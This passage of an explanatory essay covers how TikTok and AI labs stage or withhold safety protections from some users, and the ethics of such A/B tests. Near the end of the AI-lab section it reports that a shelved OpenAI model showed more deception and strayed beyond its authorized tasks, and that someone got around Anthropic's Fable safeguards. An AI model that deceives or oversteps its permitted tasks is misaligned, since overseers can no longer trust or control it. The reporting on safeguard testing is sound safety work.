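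It is also unclear whether TikTok withheld the filter from the control group or took it away. According to the Businessweek article, those users kept the old version, but Carville (2026) wrote in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* that the company had "switched off" the safeguard for them. A friend noticed that the videos the boy shared changed around the time of the assignment. If his account stayed on the old version, the assignment would not have altered his feed, and the change must have had another cause. If the filter was already running on his account, TikTok removed a protection he had. An exact timeline of the rollout would show which happened.

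### A smaller group for a shorter time

To prevent "future incidents", the staff recommended reducing the control group to less than 1 percent of users and the time each user spends in it to seven days. According to an update in the document, even a group one-tenth the size had left at least 1.8 million US users without the protection and at risk of falling into filter bubbles.

The benefit of the change would depend on what happens after the seven days. A 10 percent holdout of 15 million people lasting a year involves about 780 million user-weeks without the filter. If TikTok instead held back 1.8 million people for one week and then gave everyone the filter, the total would fall by more than 99 percent, to 1.8 million. If it held back a different 1.8 million people each week, the total over a year would be about 94 million, or an eighth of the original.

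Even the second arrangement would spare any one person months of exposure. But it would also stop TikTok from measuring effects that take longer than a week to appear, including the slow loss of users that might have been a reason for the long test. The two recommendations therefore suggest that TikTok's staff, at least after seeing this case, did not think the longer measurement was worth its risks.

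Neither recommendation would have kept minors out of the control group. TikTok says it has since refined its tests, but it has not explained how, so outsiders do not know whether it adopted the seven-day limit.

### Refresh buttons that did nothing

New York accuses TikTok of a second kind of test, in which users who asked for a protection received an imitation of it. Letitia James, the state's attorney general, sued the company in 2024, and a judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *TikTok's Motion to Dismiss Denied by NY State Court* (2025). James added the new claims in a sealed complaint at the end of August 2026, and a court made them public on October 7.

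The claims mainly concern a tool that New York calls "Algo Refresh", for people who want to clear their recommendations and start again. It appears to be the tool that Grover and Wang, two TikTok executives, announced in March 2023 as a way to "refresh" the For You feed. In messages that became a court exhibit, a member of TikTok's communications team hoped to speed up the launch of such a feature to "show progress ahead of the story" that Businessweek was preparing.

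New York alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly ran "ghost" or placebo tests of its feed refresh tool on thousands of users, including teenagers and children. When these users turned on the refresh, they believed it had worked, but their feeds did not change. TikTok allegedly compared them with users who got the working version to see how the tool affected time on the app and advertising revenue. Novak Jones (2026) reported the claims for Reuters in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*.

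According to the complaint, a TikTok product manager for digital well-being had objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". The manager also thought users might find the test misleading. If the quotation is accurate, TikTok can't easily argue that nobody saw the problem at the time.

A platform can test a button that refreshes a user's feed by randomly making it do nothing for half of the people who press it. People who press the button are unhappy with their feeds, so comparing them with people who don't press it would mix the effect of the button with the effect of being unhappy. Randomly splitting those who press it avoids this problem and also separates the effect of a new feed from the effect of believing that one has a new feed.

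TikTok could have avoided the deception by showing the button to only some users and comparing everyone who could see it with everyone who couldn't. But this takes far more people. If a fraction t of users press the button, its average effect across the whole group is t times its effect on those who press it, so the test needs 1/t² times as many people. If 2 percent press it and a placebo test needs 5,000 people per group, the test without a placebo needs 12.5 million per group, and about 250,000 of those without the button would have used it. The placebo test leaves only 5,000 people without a working refresh, but it misleads all of them.

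Misleading them may also do practical harm. Someone who presses the button to get away from videos about self-harm, and then sees more of them, may decide that the feed can't be changed. A user who knows the tool is unavailable can mute topics, search for something else or close the app. In the filter test, by contrast, most people in the control group probably did not know the filter existed, and so did not rely on it.

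New York also alleges that TikTok told users the tool would reset their recommendations, when even the working version changed them only temporarily. If so, the users who got that version also received less than they were promised.

### TikTok's replies

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court. It said in a statement that "like most companies, we regularly test new products and features" to understand how they work in the real world. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, describes a court filing in which TikTok confirmed that its tests may leave some of its traffic on "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users. James had argued that TikTok gave them an experience it had "made less safe by design".

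The two sides use different baselines. A user who stayed on the old version was no less safe than on the day before the filter's release, but was less safe than the other 90 percent of users if the filter worked. TikTok's argument therefore depends on the company having left the old version unchanged, and would fail for anyone who lost an existing filter.

The argument fits the placebo tests less well. Users whose refresh did nothing kept their original feed, but according to New York, TikTok also led them to believe it had changed. The common practice of withholding new features from a control group does not make it normal to tell people that a safety tool is on when it isn't.

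New York's new complaint attributes its claims about the filter test to the Businessweek report, so it is not independent evidence for them. The placebo allegations rest on separate material, including the product manager's messages, but the public has seen only the parts New York selected.

In a wrongful death lawsuit filed in Delaware in July 2026, other plaintiffs compared A/B tests on teenagers to "relaxing the seatbelt standards in a child's car seat" to see whether sales go up. That comparison would suit a test that loosened an existing protection. For the filter, a closer comparison would be a manufacturer that fits a better seatbelt to nine seats in ten and sells the tenth with the old belt, without telling buyers which belt they are getting.

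### The senators' questions and the courts

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent TikTok 13 questions on August 19, 2026, and asked for answers by September 1. Answers to several of them would fill the largest gaps in the evidence. The senators asked when each experiment began and ended, how many minors of each age were in each group, and which measurements TikTok used. They requested the full results, including any differences between people with the filter and those without it. They also asked whether TikTok had assessed the risks beforehand, whether it had considered leaving minors out, and who had approved the decision.

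According to Senator Blackburn's office, the senators also asked TikTok about every US experiment since January 2019 in which it withheld, disabled, delayed or reduced a protection for a control group. They asked how many people had been in such experiments since 2021, and whether TikTok still allows them on minors for business reasons. The answers would help show whether the 10 percent holdout was unusual for TikTok or its normal way of releasing protections.

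There is no public sign that TikTok replied to the letter. It did not respond when Carville asked for comment on it. The day after the deadline, Roman (2026) reported in *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* that Blumenthal was demanding answers, but mentioned none from the company.

The boy's parents sued TikTok in 2023, before the backtest became public. A judge dismissed their case in 2025 under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many claims over what their users post. An appeal is pending. In June 2026, Arkansas tried to question the boy's father in its own lawsuit and show him 15 documents, including the review of his son's account. TikTok objected that he had no personal knowledge of the documents and that they should stay sealed, and the judge agreed.

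In September 2026, a Texas judge found that TikTok had misled the public about its safety standards. *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents* (Stan, 2026) reported that the judge decided liability without a jury. Law360's *Texas Judge Finds TikTok Let Minors See Harmful Content* says the ruling covers the company's claims about content moderation and its "restricted mode", a setting meant to limit what minors see. The ruling did not concern the experiments, though New York also accuses TikTok of promising users more safety than it delivered.

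TikTok settled with Alabama the same month, in the first state case set for trial. It agreed to pay up to $300 million and to change how its app works for teenagers there. TikTok is also under pressure to settle the remaining cases, because part of Meta's payment to the states depends on whether TikTok makes similar changes. A settlement could bring new protections sooner than a trial would, but it could also leave the results of the filter test under seal, including any evidence of whether the filter worked.

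## How do AI labs release changes to their safeguards?

No internal document like TikTok's has shown how AI labs test their safeguards, so outsiders rely mostly on what the labs announce. The labs publish much more about what their safeguards do than about who gets them and when. Their announcements still show several ways of dividing protection among users, including by date, region, age and type of customer, though the labs seldom mention random assignment.

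### Routing sensitive conversations

ChatGPT runs on several models, and some handle conversations about suicide more carefully than others. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon switch a conversation to a reasoning model when its system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI's tests had found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

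By late September, OpenAI was testing model switching in live ChatGPT conversations. After strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2025) that ChatGPT might switch models mid-chat when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applies to one message at a time, and ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that these topics went beyond the acute distress OpenAI had described earlier that month.

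A broader trigger switches models for more people whose distress isn't explicit, but also for people who are writing a sad story or talking about an ordinary breakup. These mistaken switches are milder than a wrongful refusal because the user still gets an answer, but they take away the model the user chose, and many of those users evidently minded.

How much the routing helps depends on both the detector and the model that takes over. If the detector catches a share s of risky messages, and the second model reduces bad answers to those messages by a fraction r, bad answers fall by s × r overall. For example, if the detector catches 80 percent of risky messages and the second model halves the bad answers, bad answers fall by 40 percent. A broader trigger can raise s, but it does not change r.

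OpenAI changed the second part as well. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), a document from October, describes sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had selected the automatic setting or a model without reasoning. OpenAI gave speed as the reason and said that mental health experts had guided the updates. This could well be an improvement, since someone in crisis may not wait for a slow answer, but it reversed part of a design OpenAI had announced only the month before.

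Switching models message by message also makes the routing harder to evaluate. If the careful model answers one message and the usual model answers the next, the usual model's input includes the careful answer, which it may imitate. If it does, comparing switched messages with unswitched ones would understate the benefit of routing. A better test would randomly assign each user to have routing or not and compare their sensitive conversations in full, but the control group would have no routing for the length of the test. Turley did not say whether OpenAI had a control group, how many people were in the test or when it would end.

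### Predicting who is a minor

ChatGPT has additional protections for teenagers, but OpenAI can apply them only to users it believes are under 18. Teenagers who gave their true age when they signed up already had these protections. *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published on September 16, 2025, set out OpenAI's plan to identify the others by predicting users' ages. The rollout began on January 20, 2026, with ChatGPT's consumer plans outside the European Union. EU users were to follow "in the coming weeks" because of regional requirements, so the delay was for legal reasons and not part of an experiment.

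*Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes how OpenAI predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. A model uses how long the account has existed, what times of day the person is active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they have given. If the model predicts that the person is under 18, or OpenAI isn't confident about their age, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. An adult misclassified as under 18 can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification service.

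Suppose that one in ten of a chatbot's 10 million users is a minor, and that the age-prediction model recognizes 90 percent of minors but also misclassifies 5 percent of adults as minors. It would correctly restrict 900,000 minors and wrongly restrict 450,000 adults, so a third of the restricted users would be adults. The other 100,000 minors would get the adult version.

OpenAI says that the rollout helps it learn which signals improve accuracy. Live use will probably teach it more about adults mistaken for minors than about minors mistaken for adults. The 450,000 adults have a reason to complain, and their selfies show the company where it went wrong, but the 100,000 minors have no reason to report that they can still see adult material. If OpenAI tuned the model mainly on appeals, it would restrict fewer adults and might miss more teenagers without noticing.

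Mistaking teenagers for adults matters more because OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content when it rolled out age prediction, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). Age prediction alone leaves a missed teenager no worse off than before, but that teenager loses a protection if OpenAI then loosens the rules for everyone it takes to be an adult. It is therefore safer to measure the miss rate before loosening the rules. OpenAI could check the model against accounts that parents have linked to their own, where it has good reason to believe the user is a teenager. Those teenagers may not be typical, since their parents take some interest in ChatGPT.

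### Taking chatbots away from teenagers

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. It planned to phase this in by first limiting minors to two hours of chat a day and then reducing the limit (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the change affected about 10 percent of the service's 20 million users.

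Character.AI gradually reduced the chat allowance for all minors at once, rather than starting with a few users. The timing of the last step, removing chat, varied by country. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* says that the company began removing chat in the US on November 24 and then moved to other countries. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gives November 25 as the date from which under-18s could no longer use it.

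Character.AI tapered access because losing the chatbot might itself be dangerous. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but warned that some teenagers might feel as if their best friend had died. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that she asked California's public health department to alert parents. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, thought that the time limits were better than a sudden stop but that a slower withdrawal would be safer still. He also wanted the company to connect distressed users with clinicians. Character.AI said it had consulted teen safety experts, announced the change widely, and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

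The harm that led to the ban weighs against giving notice. The company was facing several lawsuits over young users, at least one of them connected to a suicide. Four weeks' notice let 2 million minors keep using a feature that the company had decided to remove, for a total of nearly 8 million user-weeks. The daily limit reduced that exposure, but at first it would not have affected teenagers who used the app for less than two hours a day.

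Neither Halpern nor Torney gave KQED a figure for how long a safe withdrawal would take, and the time needed probably differs a lot between users. Someone who chats for ten minutes a week hardly needs a month to stop. Character.AI could have ended chat quickly for light users and given the most attached ones a longer taper with more support. The heaviest users, who may be at greatest risk from the chatbots, would then have kept access the longest, so this approach would be defensible only if they actually received that support.

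The schedule also depended on knowing who was under 18. Character.AI introduced a new age-checking system at the same time. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the people suing the company, told Nolan that Character.AI had not explained how the system would work or protect privacy. A minor who passed as an adult would have kept open-ended chat after the deadline.

### Measuring refusals before refusing anyone

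Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the clearest published example of a lab measuring a safeguard on real traffic before enforcing it. They are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while still letting it help with chemistry homework. The name comes from the "constitution", a written set of rules used to generate artificial examples for training the classifiers.

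*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of the first version of the classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations from free and paying users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because that count is small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

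*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor, which ran in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. A detector that reads the model's internal activity and needs very little compute screened every exchange and passed about 5.5 percent of them to a slower, more accurate classifier. Together, the two flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. The table compares this system with the earlier one and with two designs the researchers tried along the way. The weaknesses listed are those hired testers found when they tried to get past the safeguards.

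| System | Added computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new system's most impressive result is its low cost. It adds roughly 1 percent to the cost of running a model, which is 3.5 percent of what the earlier system added. Companies are more likely to run a safeguard on all their traffic if it is cheap, so the saving affects safety as well as profit.

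The 87 percent drop in refusals that Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, compares two different kinds of rate. The first comes from a sample of conversations, and the second is a share of individual queries. A conversation can contain many queries, so the same filter would have a higher refusal rate when counted by conversation. A table in the paper gives 0.073 percent for the earlier system, which is a better comparison and makes the drop about a third. Among a million queries, that is 500 refusals instead of 730. The two intermediate designs would have refused fewer still, about 360 to 380.

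The evidence on robustness also depends on small numbers. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and found one in about 198,000 queries to the final system. If both systems were equally robust and every query had the same chance of success, testers would still have about a 15 percent chance of finding one or none in the smaller set. The other evidence also suggests that the final system is more robust, since testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a method that worked on all eight of their target questions.

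Anthropic learned from shadow mode how often the new system would interrupt ordinary users, which testers trying to break a safeguard can't show. It learned much less about attacks, because real attempts to build such weapons are extremely rare in a month of traffic. It had to rely on the testers for those. Together, the two methods check for both needless interruptions and missed attacks without withholding an existing protection from anyone.

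Anthropic calls the month in shadow mode "deployment", which could give the impression that the new system was already blocking requests. It blocked none during that month, so any improvement in protection was delayed. For a safeguard against rare but catastrophic misuse, a month's delay is easy to justify if the old safeguard is still running, and harder if no safeguard is.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

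A lab can also permanently give different customers different protections. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is available to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through separate verification programs for security teams and life scientists.

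A security team looking for flaws in its own software asks many of the same questions as a criminal looking for flaws in someone else's. If every customer had the same filter, Anthropic would have to block the team or help the criminal. Verifying customers lets it rely on information about them that isn't in the conversation.

Fable's users lose some capability because of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes any gap between the two versions' test results to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent, so the safeguards lowered Fable's score very little. For the cybersecurity tests, the company gives results for Mythos but not Fable, so outsiders can't tell how much legitimate security work Fable would refuse.

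Anthropic reached this arrangement in stages. It first gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, and later extended the program to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. It then released Mythos 5 and 5.1 each to a small group of vetted organizations before opening applications more widely for 5.2. Starting with a small group was cautious because each step gave more people access to weaker safeguards.

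The people at risk also differ from those in the earlier examples. A weaker self-harm filter mainly endangers the person using the chatbot, who probably doesn't know about it. Mythos customers ask for weaker safeguards, which mostly endanger other people, such as the owners of a computer system that a customer might attack. Those people can't opt out, so much depends on how well Anthropic vets and monitors its customers.

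By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. It is building a system that would run this monitoring on a customer's own servers. Until that is ready, some security customers can keep existing agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data. The exception suits organizations with secrets to protect, but for those customers Anthropic gives up some of the monitoring that justified removing the safeguards.

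OpenAI introduced a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity to do security work with fewer interruptions, and companies can request access for a whole team. An identity check is less demanding than a review of an organization's purpose. It mainly makes users easier to trace afterwards, which deters people who fear consequences but not someone using a stolen identity.

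### Paying customers and countries

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, drew the line by payment. In early January 2026, people were using its chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children from photographs on the social network X. X responded by limiting image generation and editing through Grok's account there to paying subscribers. It argued that this would make abusers easier to hold accountable, since a subscriber leaves payment details.

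Paying users are easier to trace, but payment isn't evidence of what they intend to do. The change reduced the number of people who could make such images, but subscribers still had the same tool, so the restriction did little for the women whose photographs they altered. The British government said the change insulted victims by turning the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

X went further in the middle of the month. It said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including paying ones. It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Dividing protection by country works poorly for this harm, because a user in a country without a ban could still make an image of someone in a country with one, and the image could then spread anywhere.

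### Stopping the release

A lab can also decide not to release a new version to anyone yet. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

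This time, unlike with the flattering GPT-4o update, tests of the model's behavior were enough to stop the release. A canary would have served little purpose, because it would have exposed people to a fault the company already knew about. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so users waited about a month longer for a new model. They missed out on a protection in the meantime only if the shelved model was safer than the old one in some other respect, such as its answers to people in crisis.

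Stopping is more disruptive once people are using a model. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic restored access on July 1. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Fable returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organizations.

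While the models were unavailable, nobody had the weaker protection. But customers who used the models for harmless work had to stop or switch to another model, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. Withdrawal makes most sense when a single successful misuse could be very harmful, because then it is too risky to leave even a small group of users with the weaker protection.

### What the labs have committed to

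METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve AI companies' published rules for handling the most severe risks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve companies include safeguards on the use of a model, and all but Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA include conditions under which they would halt plans to release one.

The frameworks rely mostly on thresholds. OpenAI's, for example, bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. This rule doesn't specify how many people should get the model first. Some frameworks do provide for different levels of access. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR reviewed allowed trusted users to have a model with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. The Mythos program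 follows that pattern.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists staged access to a model as an example of a safety measure. A company might start with vetted users, admit more people as monitoring results come in, or initially withhold the files that would let anyone run the model independently. The code does not require staged access for every release. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

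Staged access suits a new and possibly dangerous model, but not an improved safeguard for a model that the public already uses. The code's example doesn't cover how quickly a company should release such a safeguard.

The frameworks also leave out most of the harms that led to the changes at OpenAI and Character.AI. METR lists the threats each company covers, and the most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. None of the twelve entries includes self-harm or emotional dependence on a chatbot. A lab could therefore comply fully with its framework and still withhold a new self-harm filter from a tenth of its users for a year.

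### What the labs do not publish

The labs' announcements rarely include the details an outsider would need to judge a test of a safeguard, such as the size of the control group, the rule for ending the test, whether some users stay on the old version afterwards, and whether any of them are minors. Even OpenAI, which has described how it tests updates to ChatGPT's models, gives the size of its A/B tests only as "a small number of our users".

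When OpenAI wrote that description, a 1 percent test would have included about 5 million ChatGPT users. At the rate the company later estimated, about 7,500 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Whether such a test is acceptable depends on what it changes and how quickly OpenAI would stop it if problems appeared.

OpenAI has promised to announce even the subtle updates it launches, but this promise doesn't clearly cover tests before a launch or versions that the company tries on users and then drops. A person who had a bad experience with a dropped version might never learn that it was part of a test.

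It is especially unclear whether A/B tests of safeguards include minors. ChatGPT accepts users from the age of 13, so its tests could include teenagers unless OpenAI excludes them. Before it had age prediction, OpenAI could have excluded teenagers who gave their true age, but it would have had more trouble identifying those who didn't. It could now use age prediction to exclude probable minors from risky tests. Adults mistaken for teenagers would lose nothing important by being excluded too.

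None of this shows whether AI labs keep users on weaker safeguards to measure the difference. For more than four years, people couldn't tell from TikTok's public statements about its filter that some users didn't have it.

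## Is it wrong to give some users weaker protection?

Some critics of a test like TikTok's may object to companies experimenting on users at all. That objection would rule out nearly every test of whether protections work. Others may accept experiments but think a company shouldn't withhold a protection that it has ready and believes in. This second objection is much stronger, and it rules out only some tests.

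### The A/B illusion

The best-known defense of testing comes from Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist at the American health system Geisinger. Applied to software, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company may keep the old version, A, for everyone, or give everyone the new version, B, without testing either or asking its users.
2. In an A/B test each user gets A or B, so nobody gets anything that the company couldn't have given to everyone.
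3. The test also shows which version is better.
4. So the test is no worse than giving everyone A or B untested, and usually better.

In 2015 Meyer coined the phrase "A/B illusion" for the mistake of rejecting a test of two versions while accepting either version for everyone. Her examples include Pearson, an education company that gave different schools different versions of its teaching software. Two versions showed students encouraging messages and one showed none. Critics condemned the test, though nobody seems to have complained about the earlier software, which also had no messages. In the test, students who saw no messages attempted more problems.

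Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to see how common this reaction is (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019). In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly catheter infections by reminding doctors of the safety precautions. Some read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, some that the director hung a poster of them in every room, and the rest that the director assigned patients at random to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. The average appropriateness rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

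The researchers found a similar but smaller effect in six of seven other scenarios, including the design of self-driving cars and retirement plans. Healthcare workers reacted much like everyone else. In the four studies where the researchers categorized people's explanations, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a universal policy. None of the descriptions mentioned consent.

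Premise 1 is the weak point when the change is a protection. Suppose TikTok had announced that it had built a filter against runs of depressing videos, believed that it worked, and would keep the old feed for everyone anyway. Its users would have had good reason to object. Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of policies that people found about equally acceptable, and they say that many ethicists would reject a trial that gives some people a treatment already known to be worse than standard care. Their argument supports tests between two reasonable options, but it can't show that leaving people with the weaker protection is a reasonable option.

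### Do people dislike the experiment, or what is in it?

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn doubt that the illusion exists. In *Critical Condition*, they report six studies in which people accepted a company's experiment whenever they accepted all the policies in it, even if the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes or a lack of consent. When people found a policy unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment that included it, though less strongly than they rejected the policy alone.

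Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain how Meyer's result could arise even if people don't dislike experiments. For example, if 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 percent can't eat peanuts, a dessert with dairy and a dessert with peanuts are each objectionable to 30 percent, but a test of the two is objectionable to 60 percent. The fair comparison is between the experiment and whichever option each person likes less.

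Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues approximated this comparison by pairing people who had rated A with people who had rated B and taking the lower rating in each pair. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments' ratings averaged 3.48 and these lower ratings averaged 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

They criticized the hospital scenario for a different reason. Only people who read about the experiment learn that the director has two ways to prevent deadly infections and is denying each patient one of them without saying why. Those readers may object to that decision rather than to the randomizing. Their objection would be similar to the complaint against TikTok, and it would be just as reasonable without an experiment.

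Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. About 24 percent objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which is hard to explain as a dislike of the policies themselves. However, 37 percent ranked the experiment as the best of the three.

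Later replications have not settled how general experiment aversion is. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported seven replications with 5,200 participants and concluded that the original results don't hold widely. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, pointed out that the only direct replication among the seven reproduced the aversion. The other six changed several details at once, such as the number of questions and whom participants were judging, so it's unclear which change mattered.

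Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other adults during the COVID-19 pandemic. Across scenarios, 28 to 57 percent rated an experiment comparing two policies below both policies, and 6 to 35 percent rated it above both. People showed little or no aversion to trials of new COVID drugs and vaccines. The researchers had thought the pandemic might soften attitudes, because nobody could sensibly assume that doctors already knew how to treat a new disease. If that explains the response to the drug and vaccine trials, people are more tolerant of a test when it is obvious that the right answer isn't yet known.

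What people say about an experiment may also differ from what they would do. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) described to participants two untested ways of encouraging poor households in Germany to replace old refrigerators. Only 39 percent called a randomized test the morally best option. In another group, whose choices could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72 percent chose the test. However, this group could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want good data, and the households faced little harm if they received the less effective reminder.

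Some people, perhaps a quarter or more in many situations, dislike experiments in themselves, so public anger is weak evidence that a test was wrong. Both sides of this dispute agree, though, that an experiment is objectionable if one of its options is. The moral question is whether the company could defend leaving people without a protection if it were collecting no data.

### Equipoise, and what has to be uncertain

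Doctors have faced a version of this question for decades, because clinical trials often assign treatments to patients at random. In 1987 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman gave an influential answer. A doctor must not knowingly give a patient inferior treatment, so a doctor may randomize only while nobody has established which treatment is inferior. Freedman called this state clinical equipoise. An individual doctor may favor one treatment, as long as informed experts honestly disagree. The trial must also have a reasonable prospect of settling their disagreement.

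The experts' disagreement has to be about which treatment is better for the patient. A company can be confident that a filter reduces harm and unsure only how much usage it will lose. An experiment can resolve that uncertainty, but it concerns the company's interests. A clinic in the same position would be withholding an effective drug from a tenth of its patients to find out how many fewer appointments healthy people make.

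A company might answer that it never knows that much, because many safeguards fail or backfire. There is some truth in this, since engineers naturally expect the safeguards they build to work and are sometimes wrong. TikTok's 60-minute prompt for teenagers shortened their use by about a minute and a half a day. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which publicly correcting people's false posts led to more misinformation and more toxic language.

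But equipoise requires a serious chance that a safeguard leaves users worse off overall, not just a chance that it does nothing. Suppose a new filter has a 60 percent chance of doing nothing, a 35 percent chance of helping and a 5 percent chance of doing an equal amount of harm. The company is very unsure whether the filter works, yet anyone who understood those odds would rather have it. False positives count as harm, so a filter that prevents no harm and interrupts many harmless conversations is worse than no filter.

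TikTok could have made a fair case for equipoise at the beginning. The filter broke up runs of videos, some of them by people who had survived a suicide attempt, and some viewers may have found those videos comforting. But if TikTok had seriously suspected that the filter harmed people, it would hardly have given it to 90 percent of users. Even if informed people disagreed about whether the filter helped, TikTok needed to measure harm and end the test once it had an answer. In the internal document, TikTok mentions daily users and other core metrics when explaining the size of the control group.

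One could also object that Freedman's condition comes from the special duties of doctors, and that an app maker has no patients. A platform surely owes its users less than a doctor owes a patient, but it does owe them something when its own recommendation system selects the videos that put them at risk. Keegan and Matias (2018), in *Actually, It's About Ethics in Computational Social Science*, argue that people who manage online communities must make sure that their interventions work and cause no more harm than the alternatives, which is a duty to test as well as to protect. Meyer (2019) goes further in slides for a talk with the same title as the 2019 paper, arguing that organizations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment so that they learn what their policies do.

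### Withholding a protection and not yet providing it

TikTok's defense in court relies instead on the idea that a company wrongs its users only by making them worse off. On this view, people in a control group have no complaint if they are as well off as they were before, and a holdout is just a slow release.

Even if TikTok never switched off a filter that was already running, it could still have wronged users, because it seems a company can wrong people without making them worse off. If a landlord buys a smoke alarm for every apartment but leaves a tenth of them in their boxes, the tenants without alarms are no less safe than before. Most people would still blame the landlord, who is responsible for the building and could install the rest in an afternoon.

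The best reply is that every release takes time, and a company doesn't wrong its users by finishing a protection on Monday and turning it on for everyone on Thursday. The reason for the wait therefore matters more than the wait itself. If engineers are checking that the protection works, the users who are waiting benefit from the delay, because they could otherwise get a broken one.

Unlike a canary, a holdout uses people's lack of protection as a tool. If the waiting users got the protection early from another source, a company running a canary would have no reason to mind, as long as it could still spot a crash. A company running a holdout would lose its measurement, because the comparison works only if those people stay unprotected. Medical trials use control groups in the same way, but doctors are expected to have equipoise (real uncertainty about which treatment is better) and to ask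 the patients first.

### Lotteries and scarcity

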